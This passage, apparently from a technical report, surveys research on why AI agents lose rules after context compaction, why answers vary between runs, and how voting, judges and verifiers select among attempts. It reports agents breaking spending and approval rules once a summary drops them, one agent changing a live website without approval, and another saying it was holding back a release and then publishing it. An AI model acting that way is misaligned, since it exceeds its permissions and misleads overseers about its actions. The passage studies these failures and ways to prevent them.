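To check that missing rules caused the violations, Chen had three other models judge whether 81 of the summaries still contained the rule. By majority vote, 18 did. Agents working from those summaries never broke the rule, while agents working from the other 63 broke it 40 percent of the time. One judge marked every summary as having lost the rule, so a summary counted as keeping it only if both other judges said it did. A more direct experiment with GLM-5.1 supports the same conclusion. The model broke none of the rules with the full text, 60 percent of them with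 a summary that omitted the rule, and none once Chen put the rule back into that summary.

GLM-5.1's good result in the table came mostly from the summaries it writes. On the five tasks with organisational rules, it broke 7 percent of the rules when working from its own summaries and 53 percent when working from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure and the agent does not, but the agent also mattered in the same experiment. With DeepSeek's summaries, the share of rules broken ranged from 33 percent for Claude to 93 percent for DeepSeek itself.

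Compaction raised the violation rate from 0 to 50 percent for organisational policies, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write in English. For hard safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, the rate rose to only 6 percent, because training already leads models to refuse many of these requests. Chen reports that the loss was 8.3 times larger for organisational policies. That ratio is imprecise because the 6 percent represents only five violations in 84 runs. One more violation would have lowered the ratio to 6.9, and one fewer would have raised it to 10.4. But organisational policies were clearly more vulnerable, and a refund cap is one of them, since a model can't learn from general training that this shop's limit is 100 dollars.

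The overall figure of 30 percent is a poor estimate for commercial products, because Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries. In a separate test, cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that retained the rule from 88 to 23 percent and raised violations from 7 to 28 percent. A product that allows longer summaries should therefore do better. But Chen also found high violation rates with summarising tools that developers use in practice. With LangMem's tool, DeepSeek's model broke the rule in 95 percent of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70 percent.

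Repeated compaction made the loss much worse, with violations reaching 78 percent after four rounds. If the agents broke a rule only when compaction had removed it, the rule survived all four rounds at most 22 percent of the time. That implies a survival rate of at most about 68 percent per compaction, well below the 90 percent in the earlier calculation.

### What agents do once a rule is missing

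Ying and colleagues at Tencent controlled the content of the summary directly. They gave agents office and engineering tasks that the agents could finish without breaking any rule, but a forbidden shortcut became available partway through. The researchers tested five models on four of these tasks with three versions of the context, for 100 runs per version.

| What the agent had in its context | Runs with a violation |
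|---|---|
| The full original text | 0% |
| A summary that kept the rules | 0% |
| A summary that omitted the rules | 87% |

Shortening the text did no harm by itself. In one task, the agent had to plan how to return a website to an earlier version, but not carry out the plan, and to wait for the person in charge if a preliminary check failed. When the check failed, the agent whose summary kept the rule reported the problem and asked for a decision. The same model changed the live website when its summary mentioned only the goal, the failed check and the available earlier version.

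The experimenters removed the rules on purpose, so the 87 percent doesn't measure how often real summaries lose them. They also chose four tasks that had produced many violations in an earlier round. Across all ten tasks in that round, the violation rate without the rules was 62 percent, and in a task about customer refunds it was 48 percent. Models differed widely, from 30 percent for Tencent's own hy4-preview to 92 percent for MiniMax-M2.7.

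Agents sometimes break the rules even when they still have them. In another part of the study, with six different tasks, agents that had the full rules and a forbidden option broke the rules in 9 percent of runs, compared with 55 percent when the rules were missing.

The two papers measure different parts of the same risk. For a request that tests a rule, and if agents obey the rules they can see, the chance of a violation is:

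P(violation) = P(summary drops the rule) · P(agent breaks the rule when it is missing)

In Chen's 81 checked runs, the rule was dropped 78 percent of the time, and the agent then broke it 40 percent of the time, for an overall rate of 31 percent. If a better product dropped the rule 5 percent of the time, and its agent then broke it at the average rate in Tencent's ten tasks, the overall rate would be about 3 percent (0.05 · 0.62). A shop could go months without noticing, because most requests don't test the rule. The agent's own reports may not help. In one of Tencent's runs, an agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it in the next step.

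### Keeping rules word for word

The harness can protect rules from being lost in the summary by storing them separately and adding them to the context, word for word, after every compaction. Chen calls this constraint pinning. Pinning brought violations back to 0 percent for all seven models. The rules took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token conversation. Agents also completed 99 percent of the permitted requests with pinned rules, compared with 90 percent when the rule appeared only in its original place. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned text did no harm.

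Pinning requires someone, or some program, to recognise a rule and put it into words. The manager's cap is easy to quote. If she corrects the assistant's tone in five different emails, there may be no single sentence that states the rule. A pinned rule also needs replacing when the policy changes, or the harness will keep restoring the old cap.

Many products already protect some instructions in this way, depending on where the user puts them. When Chen placed a rule in the system message (the operator's instructions, which a harness normally sends with every request), compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the same rule was in an ordinary user message, by 45 points when it was in an entry from a memory store, and by 33 points when it was in the output of a tool.

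Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, summarizes the conversation but reloads most of the material from the start of the session. According to claudefa.st, a website about the product, this includes the project's main instruction file, while a rule for particular files returns only when the agent next reads a matching file. A rule that the user types into the chat is not reloaded. OpenAI's *Memories* advises Codex users to keep required rules in an instruction file or in project documents rather than rely on saved memories alone.

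Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer option that keeps the most recent messages word for word. This is useful for unfinished work, but a standing rule is often among the oldest messages. Of the four compaction methods Chen compared, simply deleting the oldest messages was the worst, with violations in 38 percent of runs. The only method with no violations kept both the beginning and the end of the conversation.

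### When the information is still there

Pinning puts a rule in the model's context, but long tasks can go wrong even if nothing has left the context. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe agents that identify a requirement early on and later violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or that see a command fail and soon try almost the same one again. They call this "behavioral state decay". The information may be in an old part of the session that the model no longer receives, or it may still be in the context window without affecting the agent's actions. They give examples but don't count how often each of these happens.

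Their remedy is a second agent that watches the first. It keeps a private record of progress, a list of facts such as requirements and file locations, and a list of what the first agent has tried and what happened. At every step, it reads the last eight messages, updates its lists and decides whether to send a short reminder. In one test, a customer claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the airline's records listed him as a regular member. Working alone, the first agent paid compensation based on his claim. When the second agent was added, it reminded the first to rely on the verified record.

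Wu and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders in every case.

| Test | Working agent | Tasks solved alone | With reminders | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 8.3 |
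| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2.4 |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 6.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 2.5 |

The gains for Opus are small. Its 2.4-point gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to two more tasks out of 85. Sonnet's gains are more convincing, but its helper was a stronger model, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice rather than memory. In support of this, a helper without any stored lists raised Sonnet's score on τ²-Bench to 60.8 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for the complete system in the same comparison.

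That comparison also gives little support to the idea that the helper should often stay silent. The score was 61.5 percent when the helper was forced to send a reminder at every step, and 60.8 percent with the memory product Mem0. The complete system leads only if the three businesses count equally, which gives extra weight to the airline, which has only 50 of the 278 tasks. Showing the agent all the stored lists was the worst variant, at 58.6 percent, but still better than no help.

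Reminders add to the cost of a task because the system makes additional calls to a large model at every step. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller and cheaper helper, slightly worsened the results of the agent it was watching until the researchers trained it as a helper. Even the Opus helper sometimes presented a guess as fact or raised a needless worry that led to extra checks.

### Notes and searchable history in Codex

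When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it introduced a different way of continuing a long session in Codex. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. It can also search the earlier windows for a requirement or test result that its notes left out.

*Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, divides the feature into three parts: a limit on the size of the active context, the notes and history, and a command that lets Codex start a fresh window. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.153.0*, adds that the model receives a count of its remaining space with each call, so it can make room before it runs out. The format of the notes is internal to OpenAI, so it is hard for a customer to build an automated check that they contain a particular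 rule.

If the model can search its history, it can still recover a detail that is missing from its notes. Suppose a detail has a 59 percent chance of surviving in the notes, as in the example of five compactions, and a search finds it 80 percent of the time when it is missing. The model then has the detail in 92 percent of cases (0.59 + 0.41 · 0.8).

Searchable history works for details the agent knows it needs. An agent that has to fix a failed test will look for the earlier results, but an agent whose notes don't mention an approval rule has little reason to search for one before paying 150 dollars. The chance of finding such a rule may be close to zero, which would leave the total near 59 percent. Searchable history can therefore supplement pinned rules but not replace them.

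The feature was experimental and off by default at launch, although OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The company published no measurements of how much it helps, and there appear to be no independent comparisons with ordinary compaction. Chen's test would suit such a comparison. The tester gives the agent a rule, lets it work through several context windows, and then asks for something the rule forbids.

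## Why does the same question get different answers?

The refund assistant may approve a claim on Monday and refuse the same claim on Tuesday, even with the approval rule in its context window both times. The model may have received the same tokens on both days. Or the tokens may have differed because the customer worded the request differently or the harness added a new date, a saved memory or another search result, though a person reading the two conversations would probably still call them the same question. To find out which happened, an engineer needs to compare logs of the complete context from each day, and can then resend Monday's context several times to see whether the answer varies.

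### Random choice and temperature

When the input is identical, the most obvious source of variation is the random draw that picks each token. The temperature setting, *T*, divides every score before the softmax, so each e^(s_i) in that formula becomes e^(s_i / T).

Suppose the next token decides between approving and refusing a refund, and the two options score 2.0 and 1.8.

| Temperature | Approve | Refuse | Chance that two runs agree |
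|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 96% |

At most points in a text, one token is much more likely than the rest, so sampling almost always picks it. But a long answer contains many close choices, and each one raises the chance that two runs will differ. Over ten choices as close as this one, two runs have about a 70 percent chance of matching at a temperature of 0.05, and less than 1 percent at 0.2.

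At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. In the example, the assistant would approve the refund every time.

Customers can't always set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature and two related settings. It describes the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. The remaining setting controls how much effort the model puts into a response, not how random the response is.

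### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

Even where temperature 0 is available, commercial services don't reliably return the same text twice. The cause is how computers add numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every step, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

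Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

According to the post, the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Many engineers believed the order varied because a graphics chip (GPU) has many cores working at once, and each adds its part as it finishes. The researchers argue that this does not happen when a language model produces text. When they multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time.

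A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. If the batch is large, each core can handle one complete sum. If it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. This is faster but changes the order of addition. Other people's requests, which the customer can't control, can therefore alter the numbers used to compute an answer without their text being part of the computation.

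Rounding differences are tiny, and they only matter when two tokens have almost the same score. A difference of 0.001 won't reverse the order of tokens scored 2.0 and 1.8, but it can reverse the order of tokens scored 1.8004 and 1.8. The model then continues from a different token, and everything after it may change.

The researchers asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so the answers first differed only in wording. Most of the variety came later, since the 992 answers that said Queens must have diverged from one another many more times.

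Longer outputs give rounding differences more chances to change a token. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, two runs would match through 1,000 tokens about 90 percent of the time, but through 20,000 tokens only about 14 percent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different result.

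### Removing the numerical variation

To fix this, Thinking Machines made the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This required changing three operations, of which attention was the hardest. Ordinary software might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, then use a different number of parts when the server is less busy. The new version fixes the part size instead. If that size is 256, the same sum is always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

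The change makes the model slower. On a smaller Qwen model running on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new software, about 60 percent longer. Thinking Machines had not put much work into making it fast, so the slowdown could probably be reduced.

The company published its code for vLLM, a widely used open program for running language models. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can adopt the method, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the provider to do so. Changing the type or number of GPUs can also alter the answers, according to the 2025 paper on numerical nondeterminism, so a shop that needs to reproduce last month's decision would have to keep the old setup as well as the old prompt.

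### What varies when an agent repeats a task

Different wording in an agent's final message may not matter if the agent took the same actions. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the actions separately. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 did 19 office tasks ten times each, a total of 1,140 runs, at temperature 1. Their ten simulated tools, such as an email search and a calendar, always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation started with the model.

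One measure compares which tools two runs used and in what order:

agreement on tools = 1 − (changes needed to turn one list of tools into the other) / (length of the longer list)

Suppose one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, while another skips the contact. Turning one list of tools into the other takes one change, and the longer list has three tools, so the agreement is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Agreement on the arguments (the details passed to each tool) is the number of details both runs share, divided by the number of distinct details across the two. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different text share two of four distinct details, which gives 0.5.

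Average agreement was 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments. The final messages matched word for word in less than 5 percent of comparisons. The gap between tools and arguments is hard to interpret exactly because when two runs use different tools at the same step, their arguments also count as different. One extra call early in a run can lower the argument score for every later step.

Vague requests caused more variation than precise ones. For tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", agreement on arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks. The choice of model had less effect on arguments, and the differences between models could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B was clearly the least consistent on tools, at 0.71, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

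Runs were also correct more often when the agent chose its tools consistently. Yagubyan split the model-task combinations at a tool agreement of 0.90. Those above it were correct 90 percent of the time, and those below it 61 percent. However, the two groups contain different tasks, and an easy task could make an agent both consistent and correct. The correlation was 0.32, so tool agreement accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in correctness.

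Agreement on arguments didn't predict correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. That may be true of the wording of a search or an email, which made up much of the variation. The grading program checked only certain details against expected patterns, so it accepted many versions of the same email. But a refund of 150 dollars instead of 100 is also a difference in one argument, and it could occur between two runs that used the same tools in the same order.

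The study also proposes a low-overhead monitor that compares an agent's first two tool calls with those in a reference run, because 60 percent of the differences first appeared there. Most of these tasks needed only two or three calls, so there were few later calls where differences could start. For an agent that makes 50 calls, the monitor could catch a much smaller share.

### Rewording, reordering and pushback

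A language model receives a reworded question as a different sequence of tokens, and training makes it likely, but not certain, that the answer will be the same. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of rewording as part of a larger experiment with 15 models. The experiment used 600 instructions from existing tests, each split into short statements. The instructions covered six kinds of work, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. One instruction is about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60.

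When the models received all the statements at once as a list, they kept 95.1 percent of their average score on the original wording. The smallest models kept 86 to 92 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost nothing. This is reassuring about average quality but less so about consistency, because a model could score 90 percent with each wording and still miss different questions each time.

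Other superficial changes have had larger effects. Yagubyan cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that changing the format of a prompt caused large swings in performance, and Lu and colleagues (2022), who found that the order of the examples in a prompt affects the result. The order of options could also matter. If the refund assistant has to choose between "approve", "refuse" and "ask the manager", a good test would present the same claims with the options in every order and count how often the decision changes.

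A user's doubt can also change a model's answer, even when it adds no information. In a 2023 experiment called FlipFlop, Laban and colleagues found that challenging a model with a question such as "Are you sure?" lowered its performance. A customer who disputes a correct refusal challenges the refund assistant in a similar way. These three results are from 2022 to 2024, so they are better evidence of what to test than of how strongly 2026 models react.

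### Instructions spread over several messages

In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, scores fell most when models received the same information one piece at a time. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user who revealed at most one statement per message. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the average score was 39 percent lower than when the model received the original instruction in a single message.

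The snowball problem shows how this can happen. The user first says that the boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so a model can already calculate an answer of 3 hours. The user mentions the melting only afterwards. Melting reduces the boy's gain to 12 snowballs an hour, so the correct answer is 5 hours, and a model that has already settled on 3 must discard that result to reach it.

The researchers found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The early answers stay in the context window, where they can interfere with the user's later corrections, much as an outdated refund cap interferes with the new one. Models trained to reason before answering did no better. In a translation task, where each message only added more sentences to translate,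 the two models tested did about as well as when they received the whole document at once.

To separate ability from luck, the researchers ran each instruction ten times and scored every run from 0 to 100. They then calculated two measures for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

A model that solves a problem in six of ten runs has an average score of 60, an aptitude (its score on its best runs) of 100 and an unreliability (the gap between its best and worst runs) of 100. It can do the task, but the user can't count on it to succeed in any given run. Spreading the instructions over several messages lowered aptitude by 16 percent on average and raised unreliability by 112 percent. The best and worst runs for the same instruction were typically about 50 points apart.

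Lowering the temperature helped much less in these conversations than with single messages. The table shows the unreliability of two models. In the conversations, the simulated user always ran at temperature 0.

| Model | Form of the instruction | Model at temperature 1 | Model at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One message | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | Several messages | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One message | 16.0 | 6.8 |
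| GPT-4o-mini | Several messages | 38.5 | 30.5 |

Numerical variation is one reason for the remaining 30 points. If a rounding difference changes one word of the model's first reply, the simulated user may respond differently, and the two conversations then diverge further with every message. In this way, variation under identical input also causes variation from different input, starting with the next turn.

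Repeating the information recovers part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction and 59.1 with the instruction in pieces. Restating all the earlier pieces in each new message raised the score to 65.3, and a single full restatement at the end raised it to 76.6. Both scores were well below the 90.9 GPT-4o reached when it received all the pieces together in a new conversation. The researchers therefore advise users to collect everything they have said and start a new conversation, which removes the failed attempts from the context.

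The researchers think their results underestimate how unreliable models are in real conversations, because the simulated user always supplied all the necessary information. The scoring was also generous, because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so it had no chance to make a later mistake. But few people reveal a request in such small pieces. A smaller experiment suggests that this matters little, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became unreliable when an instruction came in just two pieces.

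### Whether stronger models vary less

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used similar measures on two newer models, the mid-tier GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model worked through 90 cases three times, using an online service's measurements and logs to find which component had caused a failure. With so few runs, the researchers defined aptitude as the share of cases solved at least once, and unreliability as the share solved in some runs but not all.

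Researchers tested models, including Luna and Sol, as agents in two harnesses, one that let the model query the data and another, Codex, that let it write its own programs. Sol's aptitude was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher than Luna's, but Sol was unreliable in 7–8 percent of cases, compared with 32–36 percent for Luna. With Codex, Luna's accuracy was 62, 69 and 76 percent in its three runs, while Sol's stayed between 86.7 and 87.8 percent. A single run could therefore have been badly misleading about Luna's accuracy, but not about Sol's.

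Working in several steps didn't make Luna less reliable than answering in one call, and it raised the share of cases solved at least once by 10 to 11 percentage points. The tasks differ, so this result is compatible with what Laban's team found, although Bi and colleagues call it the opposite. In the failure cases, all the data was available from the start and the agent chose what to look at next. In the conversations, the user held back facts that could overturn an answer the model had already given. Sol's consistency is therefore good evidence that newer models can repeat a fully described task, but not that they can handle a request that changes as the user explains it.

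### When variation is useful, and when repetition misleads

Varied answers are useful for some tasks, such as naming a product or drafting the opening of a speech. They also help when a program can check each solution. If a model has a 20 percent chance of fixing a software bug and each attempt is independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20 percent if all five attempts are identical. Varied answers can also be put to a vote, but this works only under certain conditions.

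Variety has no such use in a refund decision, because the shop acts on the first answer it gets. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Suppose the claim in the temperature example should have been refused. At temperature 1, the assistant wrongly approves it 55 percent of the time, and an engineer who repeats the request a few times will probably notice the disagreement. At temperature 0, with the numerical variation also removed, the assistant approves it every time, so repeating the request no longer shows that the decision was close.

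In tests by Bi and colleagues, Luna failed all three runs on 26 percent of the cases when it had to answer in a single call, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer. Their figures for Sol imply that it never solved between 7 and 14 percent of the cases, about as many as it solved only sometimes, or more. As a model becomes more consistent, repeated failures may make up a larger share of its remaining errors, and running the task again won't reveal them.

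## Can a model pick the right answer from its own attempts?

When a model's answers vary, the right one may be among them. A system could run the same request several times and deliver only the best answer, but it would need a way to identify that answer.

### Producing a right answer at least once

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others:

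pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* at 0.4, three attempts include a right answer 78 percent of the time, and ten attempts 99.4 percent. When researchers have saved *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them are right, they can estimate pass@k with a standard formula, given for instance in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026):

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no right answer. If 3 of 10 attempts are right, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no right answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 percent.

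Pass@k is a ceiling, because no method of selection can deliver an answer that isn't among the attempts. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the distance between this ceiling and the actual success rate the generation-verification gap. (The similarly named pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.)

The ceiling means little when there are few possible answers. Random guessing on a four-option question has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a refund, the chance is 99.9 percent. Pass@k is more informative for open tasks, such as writing a program.

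The harness can select an answer by taking the most common one (majority voting), asking the model to judge its own candidates, or applying an outside check such as a software test or a proof checker. The attempts must have no effect until the system has chosen one. For example, a model can draft a refund decision five times, but the system must not pay any refund until it has chosen one of the drafts.

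### When a vote helps

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. A majority of five independent answers is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The vote raises accuracy from 60 to 68 percent. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same calculation shows that the vote lowers accuracy to 32 percent.

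With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be the most common. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and one wrong answer 45 percent of the time, with the rest scattered over many other answers, the wrong answer is more likely to win.

| Attempts | At least one is right | The vote picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
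| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 43% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 29% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 4% |

Ten votes do slightly better than a single attempt because they discard the scattered answers. After that, the small lead of the wrong answer becomes decisive. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that in such a case the chance of picking the right answer falls to zero as the number of attempts grows. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) adds an upper limit on that chance after *N* attempts, where *r* is the probability of the right answer and *w* that of the more common wrong one:

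e^(−N(√w − √r)²)

If the wrong answer had a probability of 60 percent and the right one 20 percent, the limit would fall below half a percent by 50 attempts. The attempts are independent because each uses fresh random draws, but they all come from the same model, so whatever makes the wrong answer likely affects every attempt.

### How much voting and self-judging recover

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples a model's reasoning several times and takes the most common answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites their gains as 5 to 17 percentage points on arithmetic and common-sense questions. Most later measurements are less favourable.

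Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an older model not trained to think at length, to generate 100 answers to each question on four tests. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and the other three are multiple-choice exams in science and other academic subjects.

| Test | First answer | Majority vote | Self-judging | At least one of 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% | 98.6% |
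| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 43.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 82.0% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 69.5% | 92.0% |

Voting raised scores by 1.5 to 5 points, while self-judging raised them by almost nothing. Lucky guesses may explain much of the high ceilings on the multiple-choice tests, so MATH500 gives the clearest picture. On that test, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between the first answer's score and the ceiling.

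Many judges together can do much better if each is weighted by its reliability. The researchers' own method, Weaver, used 33 other models as judges and reached 93.4 percent on MATH500 and 72.1 percent on GPQA Diamond. It estimates each judge's accuracy mainly from how often the judges agree with one another. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked judges equally gave only 75.4 and 41.3 percent, below the model's first answers.

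The weighting assumes judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose half the candidates are right, and each of two judges accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A candidate that one judge accepts is right 73 percent of the time, and one that both accept is right 88 percent of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, a candidate that both accept is still right only 73 percent of the time.

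Choosing among attempts has less room to improve the results of newer models. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open models with thinking. A vote over 16 attempts was right 78.4 percent of the time, and at least one attempt was right 87.7 percent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the attempts included the right answer only 43 percent of the time, so no selector could have fixed most of the failures. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) reports a gap of 14.4 points between one attempt and the best of 32, averaged over six models and four mathematics tests. The gap was smallest for strong models that were already close to a perfect score.

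Voting can make a model less accurate on some questions even when it raises the average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and found that voting backfired on 57 percent of the questions for one model and 66 percent for the other. Voting pushes the model's answer to each question towards being always right or always wrong. If a model is right 60 percent of the time on two yes-or-no questions and 30 percent of the time on a third, its average for single attempts is 50 percent. A very large vote gets the first two right and the third wrong, which raises the average to 67 percent but removes any chance of getting the third right.

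Agents have gained even less from voting. In Mehta's experiment, agents searched for documents to answer questions, and a vote over three runs added between 0.1 and 2 points. Mehta attributes this to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, that commit the agent to a wrong path and recur across runs.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. Giving agents four runs instead of one raised the share of tasks they solved at least once by about half, but voting, self-judging and comparing runs in pairs each failed to pick a correct run on some of those tasks. With some agents, selection got worse as the number of runs grew.

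The researchers also found that GPT-5, as an outside judge, generally judged the models' runs less well than the models themselves did, and they suggest that models can assess their own work more easily. But the self-judging score counts only runs that were correct, so a judge that approved everything would get a perfect score. The models' advantage may therefore partly be leniency.

Selection has worked better for some coding tasks. *FunDM* (2026) used 100 tasks for which an agent had produced both working and failing solutions. Picking a solution at random would solve 54.9 of the tasks on average. A model that read the agent's work and predicted whether it would pass the hidden tests solved 74. A perfect selector would solve all 100, so the model achieved about 40 percent of the possible improvement over random choice.

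### Whether judging is easier than answering

Methods that generate many answers and then judge them rely on judging being easier than generating. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the usual finding, but also cites a contrary result in which models were better at writing the expected results for software tests than at recognising correct ones.

The answer depends partly on the task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between producing an answer and judging one. For many computational problems, such as a large Sudoku, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. In matters of taste, a model may prefer writing that is better than its own, though there is no objective score. With facts, the gap is between recalling an answer and recognising it, and this gap also appeared in the tests of facts held in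 a model's weights.

For example, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score of basketball games from around 2013 only 50 percent of the time. When the question included a proposed score, the model accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. The first figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because random yes-or-no answers would be right half the time, while a random score would almost never be right. But the results show that the model had information it often failed to produce.

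A judge with those error rates can still be a poor filter if right answers are rare. If half the candidates are right, 87 percent of those it accepts will be right. If only 5 percent are right, that falls to 26 percent, because the judge also accepts 12 percent of the wrong candidates, which far outnumber the right ones. A model's own mistakes may also be harder for it to reject than the false scores in this test, since they are answers it was already likely to give. Davidson and colleagues didn't test selection among a model's own attempts.

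They also found a weakness with facts that change. After they trained smaller open models on a new answer to a question, the models gave that answer but accepted the old one as correct too. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar but weaker confusion on questions about which song held a given chart position in a particular week. If two candidate answers differ because one is out of date, a model that relies on its weights to judge them may accept both.

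*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that a judge of software repairs can be highly accurate on successful repairs and still accept many failed ones. For the same task, judges also tended to accept failed repairs from stronger agents more often than from weaker ones. A judge that works well today may therefore let more errors through after an agent upgrade, even if the new agent makes fewer errors overall.

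### Checks that run or prove something

An outside check produces evidence that the attempts don't contain. For mathematics, the clearest example is Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. If Lean accepts one of a hundred proofs, the other 99 failures don't matter. But someone must first translate the problem into Lean's language, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that this isn't possible for every proof. Lean also can't detect when the translation states a different problem from the one the user meant.

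Running a program is a weaker check, but it applies more widely. When Ma and Zhang's models reasoned through a question eight more times, they rarely overturned the original vote. Having them write and run eight programs helped more. When the system changed its answer only if at least six programs agreed on a different one, it corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no right answers wrong. When five programs were enough, it corrected 2.8 per 100 but made 0.7 right answers wrong. The same model wrote all the programs, so a misunderstanding of the question could still affect every one of them.

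Ma and Zhang also let a second, more accurate model overrule the first. This corrected up to 9 answers per 100, but no combination clearly beat the more accurate model on its own. An elaborate selection system built around a weak model may therefore be a poor substitute for a better model.

When a model acts as an agent, a verifier can inspect the finished work. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, that turns a task's instructions into specific requirements, runs a check for each, and keeps the evidence. They tested it on 89 command-line tasks with five saved runs each. All five runs had passed on 50 tasks and all five had failed on three, so the choice of run could change the result on only 36.

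| Method of selection | Tasks solved, of 89 | Tasks solved, of the 36 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores the record of each run | 74 | 24 |
| The best published version of that method, with a different model | About 78 | About 28 |
| Executed checks | 80 | 30 |
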